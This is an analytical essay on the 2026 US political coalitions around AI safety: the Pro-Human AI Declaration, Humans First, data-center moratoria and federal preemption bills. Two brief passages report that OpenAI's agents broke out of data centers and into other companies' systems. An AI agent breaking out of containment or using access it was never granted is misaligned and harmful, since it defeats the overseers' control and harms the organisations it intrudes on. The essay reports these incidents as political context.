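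| Conservatives (Institute for Family Studies, Humans First, Steve Bannon's *War Room*) | Technology companies threaten families, jobs and free speech | Government approval of the most powerful models, child protection, a break with China | Access to Republicans and the White House | Government approval before release |
| Data-center opponents (mostly local groups) | Higher electricity bills, lost land, environmental damage | Local bans, a national halt to construction | Voters who turn up, pressure on local officials | A halt to construction, if companies can't build elsewhere |

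### Unions and parents

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body that works alongside the largest American union federation, made eight demands in a supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It called for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, training designed around workers, a voice for workers in AI research and development, transparency, good practice in government purchasing, and protection for civil rights and democracy.

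Transparency would help anyone who wants to know what AI companies are building. A voice for workers in research might help more if it let engineers object to a dangerous training run without fear of being fired. The other six demands would do little to change how a company trains or tests its most powerful models.

The Tech Institute also rejects the idea that AI's spread is inevitable, and says AI does not replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs need. AI-safety advocates, by contrast, usually argue that AI may soon do nearly all intellectual work better than people. Both groups can oppose handing decisions to machines, but a union leader who repeated the advocates' warning about superintelligence would be telling members that their employers may soon be able to manage without them.

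Unions can work with lawmakers and negotiate with AI companies. In March 2026, labor leaders met lawmakers at an AFL-CIO event in Washington to plan a response to job losses, two days after an event funded by OpenAI, Google and other companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, pointed to an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. Such agreements let a union get part of what it wants without a new law, an option AI-safety groups lack because they have no contract to bargain over.

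Several leaders of the parents' groups have lost a child. Megan Garcia's son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Joann Bogard's 15-year-old son, Mason, died in 2019 after a "choking challenge" spread on social media. Parents like Bogard had fought technology companies for years before chatbots became common, so they already knew how to campaign. ParentsTogether, a media group that also organizes its audience politically, says it reaches one in three American parents each year.

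The Declaration adopts one of their main ideas, that companies should test chatbots the way drug makers test medicines, checking whether the chatbots increase suicidal thoughts or worsen mental illness. These tests would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But a law that kept chatbots off the market until they passed the tests would need a regulator with inspectors and the power to refuse approval, and Congress could later add tests for catastrophic risks to that regulator's job.

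Parents have less room to compromise than most lobbyists. "We don't trade lives," Garcia told Curi, saying that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill they have long wanted.

### Churches and conservatives

The Catholic Church took up AI before most of the other partners had a position on it. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It objected to presenting AI as a person, to concentrating power over AI in a few companies, and to using AI in ways that deskill or surveil workers. In a passage on autonomous weapons, it also acknowledged some researchers' fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival and said the danger deserved serious attention.

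In May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who defended workers during the industrial revolution, because AI was part of another such revolution. A year later he warned of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching. The campaign group Ekō links to an article about the encyclical in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), its petition supporting the Declaration.

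These statements do not commit the Church to a ban on superintelligence. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, signed the October 2025 call for one (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*), but his signature does not bind the Vatican. Churches have also offered principles more often than draft laws, so a senator can praise the pope's letter without supporting any AI bill.

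Protestant leaders bring more direct access to power. Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, was one of President Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. He signed both the superintelligence statement and the Declaration, giving the AI-safety community an ally in the president's religious base while the White House was dismissing the community's warnings.

Conservatives share some of the unions' and parents' worries. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes fears about jobs and about chatbots that make lonely men lonelier. Many conservatives also object to transhumanism, the use of technology to change human nature or merge people with machines. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused both Silicon Valley and the federal government of pursuing it. The complaint also applies to the AI-safety community's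 past, because several of its founders met on a mailing list for people who wanted technology to remove the limits on human life.

Some conservatives describe the dangers of AI in language that the AI-safety community would never choose. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) records a September 2026 speech in Dallas by Joe Allen, who used to report on AI for Bannon's *War Room*. Allen warned a right-wing audience about "algorithmic immigrants" that had broken out of data centers and invaded other companies. The break-ins were real, and Allen described them in terms familiar to that audience. The comparison to immigrants would probably offend most of the progressives who signed the Declaration with him.

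### Data-center opponents

Opposition to data centers is mostly local and draws people from both parties. *The People VS. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes nearly 200 Republicans and Democrats who met in a church in Richmond, Virginia, one February morning, many after driving since before dawn. Sanders and Schneier write that opponents in Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina and Michigan complain mainly about the environment and electricity prices.

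National politicians have tried to connect this anger to larger questions. In late March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building data centers. Sanders said in The Nation (2026) that the issue was whether a handful of billionaires should decide the future of humanity.

Data-center opponents have won more votes than any other partner, but they fit least comfortably with the AI-safety community. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem would overwhelm such an alliance. His example was the argument over how much water data centers use, where the two sides rarely agree on the facts.

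### The New Orleans meeting

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, spent months looking for partners before it wrote the Declaration. Max Tegmark, its co-founder and an MIT professor, spoke several times with Weingarten and organized a trial meeting in Manhattan. He then invited about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans. Nobody knew who else was coming until they entered the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026).

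Nguyen dates the meeting to early January and says the guest list was private. The Future of Life Institute has since published biographies of many participants with a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which dates the meeting to January 26–28. The participants included two people from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and one from the American Civil Liberties Union, which disagrees with Heritage on many policies. Allen attended, as did Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America, which had urged Sanders to run for president. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints sent its AI governance lead. Nate Soares of MIRI and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US came from the AI-safety community.

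The institute deliberately left out the AI industry. In 2017 it had invited technology leaders to a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants wrote 23 principles for AI research that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. All three later led competing AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on the future, told Nguyen that companies had come to dominate the discussion at other conferences because of their size and money.

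The ban was aimed at large companies, since the list of participants includes Connor Leahy, chief executive of Conjecture, a small AI company. Excluding large companies probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that nobody in the room could say which demands those companies might accept, or what they would have to give up to meet them.

Allen was surprised by how fast participants agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment, and that the law should not treat AI systems as persons. Even the least popular position in the Declaration won approval from 94% of those present. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the institute chose the guests and wrote the preamble itself. But it chose guests who disagreed about nearly everything else, and a proposal that favored one party would surely have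 done worse.

### What the signers agreed to

The institute published the Declaration on March 4, 2026, with 33 principles under five themes:

- human control over AI
- limits on concentrated power
- protection for children, families and relationships
- personal freedom and privacy
- legal responsibility for AI companies

A news agency report in Dawn gave the number of principles as 34, probably because the draft repeats the one on honesty about what AI systems can do.

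Only one principle mentions superintelligence. It repeats, almost word for word, the ban in the October 2025 statement and the two conditions for lifting it. Five others under the first theme also address loss of control. They call for humans to remain in control, for people to be able to override AI systems, for an off-switch, for independent review of systems that may be hard to control, and for a ban on systems that copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision or resist shutdown. A principle under the second theme opposes any development that would irreversibly limit humanity's future, which is close to the definition of existential risk.

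That makes seven of the 33 principles. Several of the principles on company accountability, such as independent safety standards and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, would apply to disasters as well as everyday harms. Most of the rest concern other issues, such as chatbots that encourage addiction, unlabeled AI content, monopolies, or people's right to delete their data.

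Teachers, actors and evangelicals therefore signed a call for a ban on superintelligence, which no petition from the AI-safety community alone could have achieved. But the signers agreed only "with the spirit" of the principles. Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy organization, wrote when it signed that the parts about liability and competition needed more work. PauseAI US is stricter with its own members. Felix de Simone, one of its organizers, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they support its proposed solutions.

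The text also leaves out the subjects most likely to divide the signers. It does not mention China, on which Sanders and Bannon want very different policies. It has nothing on collective bargaining, which may be why the AFL-CIO Tech Institute added its own demands. None of the 33 principles mentions electricity, water or land, the main complaints of people fighting data centers.

By November 2026, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed. The signers included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, also signed, so the industry ban did not apply to signing.

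The number of organizations in a coalition is a poor measure of its strength. The signers listed with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen, but also a tutoring company, a sports-photography website and a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence. Several names appear twice. The Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union are not on the list, although their staff took part in New Orleans.

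Some leading AI-ethics organizations are also missing from the list. DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, and Data & Society, whose policy director had warned against campaigning for "AI safety", instead joined a separate coalition listed by the AI Now Institute, along with Friends of the Earth and many others. Two groups, the Demand Progress Education Fund and the Economic Security Project, belong to both.

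Weingarten told Nguyen that the teachers could have campaigned for child safety alone, but they could have put only limited pressure on lawmakers. She said that acting with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives would give lawmakers reason to be nervous. She called the Declaration a first step, and lawmakers will be nervous only if the signers go on to act together.

### The poll and the advertising

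The institute also asked 1,004 likely voters about the principles in February 2026. Eighty percent chose an approach that keeps humans in charge, and 10% chose fast progress with few rules. But the first option also included privacy, protection for children and accountable companies, and nobody had to give anything up to choose it. On the ban on superintelligence alone, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. Seventy-seven percent agreed with a rule against exploiting children's emotional attachment.

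A few days before releasing the Declaration, the institute began an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, put the campaign's budget at up to $8 million and said it was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute told reporters that people in these states were already feeling AI's economic effects. All five states also had a Senate election in November, although the institute is a charity and is not allowed to campaign for or against candidates.

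The partners lent their names to the campaign, but the institute ran the advertising, the poll and the meeting. It also employed one person to work with unions and a moral theologian to work with religious groups. Ekō promoted the Declaration to its supporters, who number 23 million by its own count, which was more useful than a signature. Its petition presents the issue as a fight with billionaires who treat the world as a laboratory, a message that would probably appeal more to Ekō's audience than to Bannon's.

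### Humans First and the attempt to share staff

Humans First tried to go further by putting left-wing and right-wing organizers in the same group. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 extinction statement, started Humans First as an internal project and then made it independent. The group began campaigning at the end of February 2026 and had held nine town halls by mid-March. Allen left *War Room* to help start it. Amy Kremer, a founder of the conservative Tea Party movement who helped organize Trump's January 6, 2021, rally, recruited on the right. Alex McCoy, who argues that the AI-safety community needs allies with power of their own, recruited on the left.

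The group adapted its message to its audience. In Florida it supported Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would stop children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's permission. The state senate passed the bill, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote, and Kremer led protesters to his office.

In New York, more than fifty people came to a town hall in a church on the Upper West Side, where all three speakers from Humans First had backgrounds in left-wing organizing. Spitfire News pointed out a contradiction between the audience's fear of mass surveillance, which nearly everyone raised a hand to express, and the group's request that they back the Florida bill, which would probably require adults to upload identity documents to prove their age.

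Humans First also asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and from those companies' largest investors. The pledge appealed to voters who distrust the whole industry. It would have given candidates a reason to turn away help from Public First, the main election spender on the AI-safety side, because Anthropic funds it.

The experiment lasted about a month after the New York meeting. In April, Humans First relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer in charge. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original plan had been a great idea in theory, but that the left and the right used different words and worked in completely different ways. The article gives only her side, so her explanation may be incomplete.

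On May 18 more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the conservative version's letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. This demand fits the AI-safety community's aims and would reduce catastrophic risk more directly than most of the Declaration. The mixed group probably could not have gathered those signatures, since many of Trump's allies would hesitate to join an organization whose staff included people who had campaigned against him.

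The group's origins made it easy for opponents to attack. While the New York meeting was still going on, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the group online of wanting to censor people. Others accused it of astroturfing, or presenting a campaign organized by funders as spontaneous public feeling. The publisher Jordan Schachtel argued that a regulatory program had been repackaged to appeal to conservatives.

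Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz, whose money had supported the Center for AI Safety, had not given to it for several years, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. She said Humans First had taken nothing from him and that she was raising money herself. Her answer addresses who was funding the group in May but leaves out that an AI-safety organization created it, as The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) also reported. That origin does not make Kremer's concern about chatbots and children insincere, and the 60 people who signed her letter did not need an AI-safety group to form their views of large technology companies.

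### The September assembly

On September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought many of the partners together in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day event attended by nearly 300 people. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and said he hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to pause advanced AI when they met the following week. Bannon spoke next, saying "We're not doomers" and calling for the removal of all Chinese citizens from American AI laboratories. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported little sign that the two agreed on how to regulate AI.

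The rest of the program included people from most of the partner groups. The day before, Curi listed Weingarten, Garcia, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals among the speakers. She also listed Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic had made news that month. Unlike most of the other speakers, Coxon could speak from experience about work inside the AI companies.

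Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), though the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown that weekend may have influenced her more. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill later in September, and it has not become law. Trump had called the warnings about AI a hoax the day before the assembly. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the United States.

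The House was then preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to shield people from the electricity costs of new data centers. The Declaration had left out electricity costs, the complaint closest to a vote that week.

### A standing coalition

The same day, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced a different alliance with a confusingly similar name. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the businessman Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty. Unlike the Declaration, it has a chief executive, an executive director and a program of work in five areas:

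- coordinating policy at the state, federal and international levels
- designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair"
- helping countries other than the United States and China to work together
- developing campaigns from messages that move people to act
- creating demand for better AI products

Members who share this work have to make decisions that people who only sign a statement can avoid. The word "open" could cause disputes if it means models that anyone can download and modify. People who fear company power and people who fear homemade weapons already disagree about those models. The messaging program resembles the shared research body that a climate communications specialist proposed, but it is run by a campaign, which has a reason to prefer certain results.

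The coalition's steering committee, which guides its longer-term work, has five members: the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the AI research institute Mila, the philanthropic organization Omidyar Network and Ergo Impact. None of them is a union, parents' group, church or conservative organization, the kinds of partners that made the Declaration unusual. Some of those partners may be among the coalition's other members.

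Foundations have found it easier to share money. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes ten foundations, including Omidyar Network, that together promised $500 million over five years for work on AI in the arts, labor, democracy, education and security. Foundations can cooperate like this because they have no members who might object to their partners. A union president has to win re-election, and a conservative activist depends on followers who may see any deal with the left as a betrayal.

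Examples of these groups lobbying together are harder to find than statements they have signed together. The clearest is still the defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, before the Declaration. Since March 2026 the partners have mostly lobbied separately. Garcia has pressed Congress to protect children, conservatives have asked Trump to require government approval of new models, and the AFL-CIO has gathered lawmakers to discuss jobs.

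### Encode's narrower approach

Encode, a youth-led group that joined the New Orleans meeting and signed the Declaration, connects present harms with catastrophic risk in another way. It represents one constituency, young people, rather than trying to hold opposing political camps together in one organization. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while still at school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerized risk scores. This was a typical AI-ethics cause, since such scores can discriminate by race.

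The group later began working on laws about the most advanced models. In 2024 it cosponsored SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. It then worked on the bill's successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode AI, was a central figure behind that law.

Encode can be open about its concern with both present harms and catastrophic risk, because both concerns follow from its members' age. Young people are growing up with chatbots and deepfakes, and they have the most years to lose in a catastrophe. A legislator who hears from Encode about a deepfake bill one month and a frontier-model bill the next can see the same interest behind both.

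A group that speaks for one constituency won't necessarily take up AI-safety bills. The Young People's Alliance, which organizes students on 55 campuses in five states, also sent someone to New Orleans, but the AI coalition it leads works on companion chatbots and their effect on human relationships. Encode pursues both kinds of bill together because its leaders chose to and hired lawyers who could draft them.

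Encode cannot mobilize a union's members or a pastor's congregation, and SB 53 had a determined sponsor in the state senate, so nobody can say how much Encode contributed to its passage. But California passed the law four months before the New Orleans meeting, and the much larger alliance that formed there has not yet won passage of a law.

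## How allies change a coalition's demands and priorities

Only seven of the 33 principles in the Pro-Human AI Declaration deal directly with losing control of AI. Most of the others reflect what unions, parents, churches and conservatives want. If a group campaigns for all 33, its members and donors may put most of their effort into the other 26. Opponents of a broad movement fear that this ends in movement capture, where goals other than the founders' come to dominate the movement.

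### Leicht's case against a movement

The most detailed version of this argument comes from Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay he published in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared. It rests on four premises:

1. Useful safety policy keeps changing. The way companies build dangerous systems changes, and so do the rules that would restrain them. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would now be asking for something unworkable.
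2. Popular movements need fixed demands. People join for a few specific requests and judge the movement by whether it wins them, so new goals feel like betrayal and cause splits.
3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show that they are still on course. AI-safety campaigners have nothing similar to count.
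4. Nearby causes are easier to rally around. Fear for jobs, anger at corporations and concern about discrimination or the environment would bring people in, and would still be there when the leaders wanted to talk about extinction.

Leicht concludes that the movement would drift toward these nearby causes or get stuck on outdated demands. He thinks this could be worse than having no movement. A legislator can win the votes of people who "want AI regulation" with a law that does little about catastrophe, and so has less reason to support one that does more.

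### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true of technical thresholds but much less true of the main policies. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, called for published safety protocols, yearly outside audits, whistleblower protection and a way to shut a model down in an emergency. Two years later, AI models had changed enormously, but Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* listed similar measures, such as whistleblower protection, incident reports and "kill switches", among those that might win large majorities in both parties.

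Leicht answers that such measures are too small to excite anyone. Together, his first two premises imply that no demand can both excite people and stay current. But even modest demands can still provoke opposition. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the leading AI companies fought SB 1047 even though it was the sort of moderate proposal that AI-safety advocates preferred.

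His example for the second premise is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different reasons behind one policy and won, but UKIP, the party most identified with the cause, could not rally them around other issues. The example supports his claim that leaders can't easily redirect a movement, but it also shows that a fixed demand can keep such a coalition together long enough to win, which is all a movement needs if the demand is a good one. Small expert communities also dislike changes of direction, as Anthropic found when it dropped its promise to pause.

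The third premise, that the potential allies lack a common goal, is the strongest. According to Transformer, climate groups disagree about a great deal but still form a coherent movement because they all want to slow and reverse global heating. Striking screenwriters, neighbors of a data center and researchers who study superintelligence share no such goal. Campaigners against nuclear weapons had a similar difficulty because nobody could measure the chance of a war, but they could at least count warheads and treaties.

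Campaigners who lack a good measure of success may celebrate the wrong thing. Leicht gave the example of a company that keeps its most advanced models for internal use, which looks cautious but can be counterproductive. A movement could easily have claimed Anthropic's halt to general releases in November 2026 as a victory, although the company's 14-day wait before using a new model for its own AI research is more relevant to the danger of AI improving itself.

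Plenty of evidence supports the fourth premise. Existential risk came last when Trippenbach and colleagues tested themes for campaign messages, and local voters have turned out against data centers as they never have against superintelligence. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report drawing on a Politico investigation, says no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, while 659 did in the 2026 campaign.

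Advocates of a broad movement reply that existential risk may reach the agenda only alongside other causes. Transformer suggested that AI-safety advocates might be unable to reach their goals without wider support. The Israeli report says pro-regulation groups succeeded in November because they turned an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children and data centers. But a voter who saw an advertisement about data centers may not have heard anything about extinction. If the everyday worries replaced the fear of extinction, the groups' success supports Leicht's prediction more than it undermines it.

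Another reply is that the public already sees these issues as one problem. Alex McCoy makes a version of this argument when he calls problems with jobs, surveillance and data centers symptoms of the unchecked power of a few executives. If voters agree with him, a campaign on data centers can't capture a movement against dangerous AI, because supporters see the two as the same movement.

NBC's exit poll and the Times/Siena poll both treated AI and data centers as a single item, so they can't show whether voters themselves link the two. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #85*, published the week after the election, found it hard to judge how much job losses, harm to children or loss of control had affected votes. It noted that campaigns against data centers had focused on the environment, noise and utility bills.

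One way to find out whether opponents of data centers also care about superintelligence is to see who loses interest when companies address their local complaints. In March, AI companies signed a White House pledge that data centers would not raise household electricity bills. Voters restricted data centers anyway, so many of them either didn't believe the pledge or had other objections, though nobody has shown that those objections included superintelligence.

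### Would a data-center moratorium lower catastrophic risk?

Opposition to data centers is the cause most likely to take over a coalition's agenda, but an AI-safety group loses little by supporting a moratorium on building them if that would also reduce catastrophic risk. The basic argument that it would is sound, because companies make AI more capable partly by training it with more computing power, which requires data centers.

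A local moratorium has little effect on total computing power because a company can build in the next county or state. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* cites a Politico report that large companies might do that. The same report predicted that the election results would make data centers more expensive but not stop them.

Many local refusals could still together delay construction, because data centers need sites with spare electricity, and those may be scarce. Texas had welcomed data centers, but in August Governor Greg Abbott froze new grid connections after requests exceeded five times the grid's record peak demand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).

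A national moratorium would have a larger effect. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for one, and after the election Josh Hawley of Missouri became the most senior Republican to support the idea. But it would leave existing data centers running, and companies could put newer chips in them or move computing power from customers to training. They could also build abroad. The Cato Institute, which opposes a national ban, cites Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, though Google may have wanted to build there anyway. The US government could make relocation harder by restricting chip exports, but that would be a separate policy, and residents worried about noise have no reason to ask for it.

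Companies can also get more out of the hardware they have. Suppose, as a made-up example, that companies triple their training hardware every year and better methods triple what they get from each chip. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold in two years. Even if a moratorium stopped all growth in hardware, better methods alone would produce the same 81-fold increase in four years. If companies built enough abroad to double their hardware each year, the increase would take about two and a half years, so the moratorium would delay it by roughly five months.

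It is unclear whether a shortage of chips would speed up or slow down the development of efficient methods. It gives researchers a stronger reason to look for these methods, but they need chips to test them. The Center for AI Safety thinks AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe before the supply of data centers limits it. Karnofsky warned in 2023 that researchers could keep improving their methods during a ban, and that AI could then advance suddenly when the ban ends.

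The political effects may matter more than the physical ones. A national moratorium would show that Congress can halt part of the AI industry's growth, and legislators who voted for it might find it easier to vote later on AI training. The Center for AI Safety observed that politicians quickly changed their positions on data centers as public opinion moved. But a legislator could also vote for a moratorium and tell voters that the AI problem was being handled. If data centers moved abroad, American inspectors might also be unable to reach them, which would make a later agreement on training harder to enforce.

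Backing restrictions on data centers would also hurt the coalition's relationship with another partner, labor unions. Transformer reported in June that unions had helped defeat bills restricting data centers in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. One likely reason is the construction work. OpenAI promised union jobs when it started building in Michigan.

A local moratorium probably does almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. A national one would probably provide some time, but nobody knows how much, or whether anyone would use it to make AI safer. An AI-safety group can reasonably support a national moratorium as a way to gain time and allies, but it would mislead its supporters by presenting the November ballot measures as progress in reducing extinction risk.

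### The Great American AI Act

Allies can also change which deals a coalition is able to accept. The best example is the Great American AI Act, which Leicht thought worth passing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026.

The discussion draft appealed to the AI-safety community because it would set binding federal rules for companies that had trained one of the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes these rules in detail. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or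 an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. Companies would have to publish plans for managing such risks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

The audits went further than state law, since auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it was following its own plan. The draft did not require companies to act on the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

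In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Proponents described this preemption as narrow, but Transformer noted that it might override some child-safety laws without replacing them. It would also stop states from strengthening their own rules on the most advanced models. The federal audits and disclosure rules would also expire after three years.

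AI-safety groups disagreed about whether this was a good trade, and several prominent ones opposed it, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. In July, Leicht argued in *The Flood* that they did so partly because of the alliance they had joined to defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025. He said the alliance was so broad that it could agree on little except stopping things. In his view, child-safety groups, unions and populists would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk, so their AI-safety partners couldn't either. He thought the groups also expected a better offer later, as AI became a bigger issue.

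His best evidence is an advertising campaign that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against Trahan. By his account, the group didn't mention the draft's safety rules and instead linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. A group worried mainly about the quality of the audits would be unlikely to choose those images, unless it thought they would persuade the public better.

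Groups criticized the House lawmakers' AI draft, which would preempt some state laws, for different reasons. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that state lawmakers had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake". Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, opposed limiting states' power to protect working people. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports both statements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

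Carson's reason sounds like Shuler's, which fits Leicht's reading. But someone who cared only about extinction could also have rejected the draft. California and New York had passed binding rules on the most advanced models, and Congress had passed none. It was risky to give up the states' power to improve those rules in return for federal ones that would lapse in three years. The alliance may have kept some groups from accepting the trade, while others would have refused it anyway.

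The AI-safety groups did not decide the draft's fate, either. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had worked with Obernolte on an earlier AI task force. Leicht agreed that the bill was very unlikely to pass, but he worried more that other politicians would see what happened to Trahan and decide not to propose trades of their own.

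### The bills of late 2026

Trahan, at least, was not frightened off. By early December she had revised another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and two more proposals had appeared. Transformer compared the three that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Distinctive rules for advanced AI | Effect on state laws |
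|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, June) | Published safety plans, with audits every six months | No state rules on developing models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws stay |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Stronger state laws stay |
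| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to outsiders, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws stay |

Other causes do not seem to have crowded out catastrophic risk, since these bills are not mostly about jobs, children or electricity. They include a power to block a dangerous model, which goes well beyond anything in the June draft, and limits on the growth of capabilities, which are close to what the most worried people want. The broad alliance seems to have got what it wanted on state laws without weakening the rules on advanced AI.

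The alliance doesn't deserve all the credit for the stronger new proposals. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents, the AI chiefs' own call for a slowdown and the Democrats' victory in November could each explain them. The groups that rejected the June draft were right that better proposals would follow, but they could not have known what would produce them.

Bills are also easier to write than to bring to a vote, so other causes may crowd out catastrophic risk by taking up Congress's time, even if the text of the safety bills doesn't change. In September, the AI-related bill closest to a House vote was about electricity costs.

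Refusing preemption will make it harder to get a bill through Congress and signed. Blair Levin, a former telecommunications official, told Broadband Breakfast before the election that a Democratic House would refuse to override state laws broadly, and that President Trump was unlikely to sign a bill that left them in place. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a policy group, said the 2025 fight had made even narrow preemption suspect, because opponents called any proposal "a gift to big tech" before discussing what it would do. Another panelist, Evan Swarztrauber, thought preemption limited to safety testing might still be possible. The AI-safety groups turned down a fairly similar bargain in June.

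Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that with 56 seats in the new Senate, Democrats need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and he thought an AI bill could probably get them. By his count, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republicans in the House. He doubted that a strong bill could win that many at the current level of public concern.

The measures he considered most likely to pass would appeal to different allies. He suggested that 70 to 90 senators might vote to make AI companies protect their models from Chinese theft, and that majorities in both parties probably supported stricter controls on chip exports. Both measures could reduce catastrophic risk. But senators who vote for them to beat China may later oppose a treaty with China, so national security allies could shift the coalition's demands away from reducing that risk, just as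 unions or parents could. Wiblin thinks export controls would strengthen the American position in treaty negotiations, but that is true only if a president wants a treaty.

### A single demand or a wide platform

In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on their book's website, MIRI's leaders Yudkowsky and Soares propose a way to get many allies without taking on their causes. They ask people to unite behind a ban on superintelligence and nothing else. Supporters may hold any view on AI art, military drones, self-driving cars or AI in schools, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask those who care about these issues to work on them separately.

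Yudkowsky and Soares are responding to people who wanted a simpler message against AI in general. They think a coalition would fall apart if its members first had to agree on a long list of loosely related questions. Their model is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union saw each other as a terrible threat but treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger. The two countries cooperated on a direct line between Washington and Moscow and on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

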